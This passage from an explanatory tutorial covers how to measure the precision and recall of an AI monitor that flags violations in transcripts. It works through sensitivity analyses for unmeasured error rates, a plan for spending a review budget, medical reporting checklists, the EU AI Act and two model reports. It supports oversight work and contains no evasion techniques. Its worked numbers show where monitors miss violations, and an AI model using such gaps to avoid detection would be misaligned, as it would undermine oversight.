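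The table applies this to three quantities. Each row changes one of them and keeps the company's other estimates as they are.

| Quantity nobody measured | Range tried | Recall | Recall is 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of false flags that reviewers accept | 12% to 55% | 70% down to 39% | 50% |
| Share of violations that auditors recognise | 40% to 100% | 38% up to 60% | 66% |
| How many times likelier employees are to open an unflagged transcript if it contains a violation (no random audit) | 5 to 20 | 37% up to 70% | 8.6 |

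In the first row, 12% matches the average effect in the medical studies, and 55% is how often very experienced radiologists misgraded mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The company would pass as long as its reviewers accept fewer than half of false flags. The false-flag test gave a range of 33% to 47%, so it would settle this doubt.

The second row is more worrying because blind reviewers who read the flagged transcripts recognised 70% of the violations, only just above the tipping point of 66%. The auditors could recognise an even smaller share, which the company could measure by planting known violations in the audit pile.

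The third row concerns a company that has no random audit, only the 2,000 transcripts its employees opened on a hunch, 100 of which contained violations. In their earlier tutorial, Arifin and Yusof describe Zhou's method for this situation. The analyst assumes a ratio between the chance of checking a case with the problem and the chance of checking one without it, then calculates accuracy across a range of ratios. If *k* is that ratio for unflagged transcripts, the number of missed violations is 98,410 / (1 + 19*k*), where 19 is the number of clean transcripts the employees opened for each violation they found. The true ratio in the example is about 13, but the company cannot know that.

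Whether a tipping point of 8.6 is plausible depends on how the employees chose which transcripts to open. If they opened transcripts only after something had broken, they could easily have been 50 times as likely to open one with a violation as one without. If they were merely curious, 8.6 would be far-fetched. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025), which deals with patients who drop out of clinical trials, similarly warns against interpreting the size of a tipping point apart from the assumptions behind it.

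Varying one doubtful quantity at a time can also miss a failure. If reviewers accept 47% of false flags, recall is 54%. If auditors recognise only 80% of violations, recall is 55%. The monitor passes in either case, but if both are true, its recall is 49% and it fails. The company should therefore vary doubtful quantities together as well. Arifin and Yusof describe one way to do this, which is to plot the "test ignorance region", the set of all combinations of recall and specificity that are consistent with the data.

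Some conclusions hold across the whole range. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) varied the assumed sensitivity of an imperfect reference test. For every value below 100%, the upper bound on the new test's sensitivity stayed at or below its apparent sensitivity, so the apparent figure was too high, though the exact error was unknown. Similarly, the company's original 98% is well above every recall in the table.

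### Spending 3,000 reviews

Suppose the company can afford 3,000 reviews on top of its ordinary review of flags. A sensible plan would be:

| Use | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Random audit of unflagged transcripts | 2,500 |
| Test flags (200 false, 40 true) | 240 |
| Blind re-review of randomly chosen flags | 160 |
| Adjudication of disputed flags and audit finds | 100 |

The audit gets most of the reviews because only one unflagged transcript in 246 contains a violation, whereas every false flag in the test provides information about *f*. The company would estimate recall most precisely by auditing about 11 unflagged transcripts for each false flag it tests. Near that ratio, another 100 reviews would narrow the interval for recall by about half a percentage point, whether they went to the audit or the test.

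*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar rule for dividing a budget between cheap AI scores and expensive human labels. The human labels should account for the same share of the variance as of the cost. By that rule, the paper's own experiment used too few human labels. Their share was 5%, and about 17% would have been best for precision, although the smaller share saved a lot of money.

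**More false-flag tests** mainly improve precision. With 200 false flags, the company knows precision to within about seven points, and another 100 would reduce that to about six. A company that cares more about wrongly accusing people than about missing violations should move reviews from the audit to these tests. If it doesn't know how to split those reviews between true and false flags, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests starting with a pilot of about ten of each and using the results to divide the rest.

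**Blind re-review** provides a second estimate of precision. The company mixes 160 flagged transcripts into the audit pile, and the blind verdicts will differ from the original ones on about 54 of them. Once adjudicators settle these, the company can estimate precision to within seven or eight points, about the same margin as the false-flag test gives. Combining the two estimates reduces the margin to about five points. A large gap between them could mean that the test flags were too easy to reject.

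The other adjudications go mostly to the audit's finds, of which there would be about 35 at the 1% false-alarm rate considered earlier.

A larger audit would find more real cases. An audit of 2,500 transcripts should find about ten, which would put recall between about 45% and 76%. Because that range extends below 50%, the company would still not have shown that its monitor reaches 50% recall. It would need to audit about 7,000 transcripts for the whole interval to lie above 50%.

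Sampling by the monitor's score can yield more information from the same number of checks, but the best way to divide the checks among score groups depends on where the violations are. Choi and colleagues grouped a model's exam answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. The typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when they checked equal numbers from each group and 2.5 points when they checked each group in proportion to its size.

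In the running example, by contrast, splitting the reviews equally works better than sampling in proportion to size. We assume, as before, that 300 of the 400 missed violations are among 8,410 transcripts with fairly high scores. With 2,500 reviews, the standard error of the estimated number missed is about 122 if the company samples in proportion to size and 94 if it splits the reviews equally. The best split, known as Neyman allocation, makes each group's sample proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts. Here it assigns about 855 reviews to the high-scoring group and 1,645 to the rest, which lowers the standard error to about 89.

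A company that wants to estimate recall for each kind of violation should decide this before it draws the sample. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) estimated dollar totals from administrative texts that AI systems had labelled. With 100 human-reviewed texts, the best allocation for estimating the overall total gave a typical error of 5.6% for that total and 10.9% for the worst single year. A compromise allocation raised the error for the total to 6.0% and lowered the error for the worst year to 9.9%. With 200 texts, the compromise no longer helped the worst year.

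Having a second AI do the audit, and using people only to measure its error rates, may not save human labels. Choi and colleagues compared this approach with direct human checking for 56 pairs of models, in which one model answered exam questions and the other judged the answers. The AI judge saved human labels in only six pairs. In one pair, the judge was right 84% of the time, but measuring its error rates would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. By their formula, an AI auditor that caught 90% of the missed violations in the running example would save human labels only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.3% of clean transcripts.

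### What a report must state

The most developed reporting rules come from medicine. STARD-AI, a checklist for studies of diagnostic AI, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). It has 40 items. According to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows the checklist, 14 of these are new and four were revised for AI.

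*QUADAS-3* is a tool for judging other people's accuracy studies. Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published it in February 2026 as the successor to the widely used QUADAS-2. *Clinical Performance Assessment* is guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images. The FDA lists the September 2022 version as final, though its recommendations are not binding.

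None of these covers AI agents, but most of their requirements carry over. A report on a monitor should state:

- How many cases the AI read and flagged, how many of each group people checked, and why they did not check the others. STARD-AI and QUADAS-3 both call for a flow diagram.
- The full table of the AI's judgments against the reference verdicts, with an interval for each estimate, so that readers can redo the calculation.
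- Who gave the reference verdicts, what instructions they had, and how they settled disagreements. The FDA also recommends that these people should not be the ones whose performance with the software is under test.
- Whether they knew the AI's judgment, which is a separate item in STARD-AI.
- How much time passed between flag and verdict, and what anyone did about the case in the meantime.
- How the evaluator chose the cases. The FDA allows studies to include extra abnormal cases but advises against choosing them by how the software performed. It also warns that extra abnormal cases distort precision.
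- Whether anyone had used the cases before. For reused test cases, the FDA recommends an access log, a small fixed limit on the number of uses, and a barrier that keeps developers from seeing them.
- Which quantities nobody measured, and how the conclusions change across plausible values.

QUADAS-3 asks assessors to judge each estimate separately, whereas QUADAS-2 asked them to judge the study as a whole. This suits monitors well because the same exercise may give a company a sound estimate of precision and a worthless one of recall, and a single grade would hide the difference. Assessors also start by describing an ideal study. For a monitor, that would be a large random sample of all transcripts, each investigated in full by people who never learn how the monitor classified it. The report can then explain how the actual study fell short.

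A complete report can still describe a bad study. A company that showed its reviewers every flag satisfies the STARD-AI item on blinding as long as it reports having done so. Teams also skip items. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the row for the intended sample size and how the researchers determined it is blank, though that row may matter most in an audit of rare violations.

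Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require the instructions for a high-risk AI system to declare its accuracy and the metrics used. It will also require developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This would cover a high-risk system that keeps learning from its own confirmed flags.

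Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Systems put on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

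Article 15 also doesn't specify which accuracy metrics are relevant, so a provider might try to declare a confirmation rate. Technical standards could specify the metrics, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and that it covers quality management.

### Two model statements

The company could report its result like this:

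The monitor read 100,000 transcripts and flagged 1,590. Reviewers who had seen its explanations confirmed 978 flags (61.5%). In a test, the same reviewers accepted 80 of 200 false flags and about 97% of true ones. Correcting for these error rates gives a precision of 38% (95% interval 29% to 44%). Auditors who did not know the monitor's decisions read 2,000 random unflagged transcripts and found 8 violations, which implies about 394 among all 98,410 unflagged transcripts. Estimated recall is 60% (43% to 78%, or 38% to 81% if precision and the number of missed violations are both at their limits). We have not shown that recall meets our 50% requirement. We did not measure how many violations the auditors overlooked, but if they overlooked more than about a third, recall is probably below 50%. Nobody acted on a flag before the reviewers gave their verdicts.

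Now suppose the company had run the same false-flag test but audited only 100 unflagged transcripts, and found nothing. It should then write:

> Precision is 38% (95% interval 29% to 44%) after correcting for reviewers' tendency to accept false flags. Auditors read 100 random unflagged transcripts and found no violations. An audit this small cannot rule out about 2,900 missed violations, so recall could be as low as 17%, and we make no claim about it.
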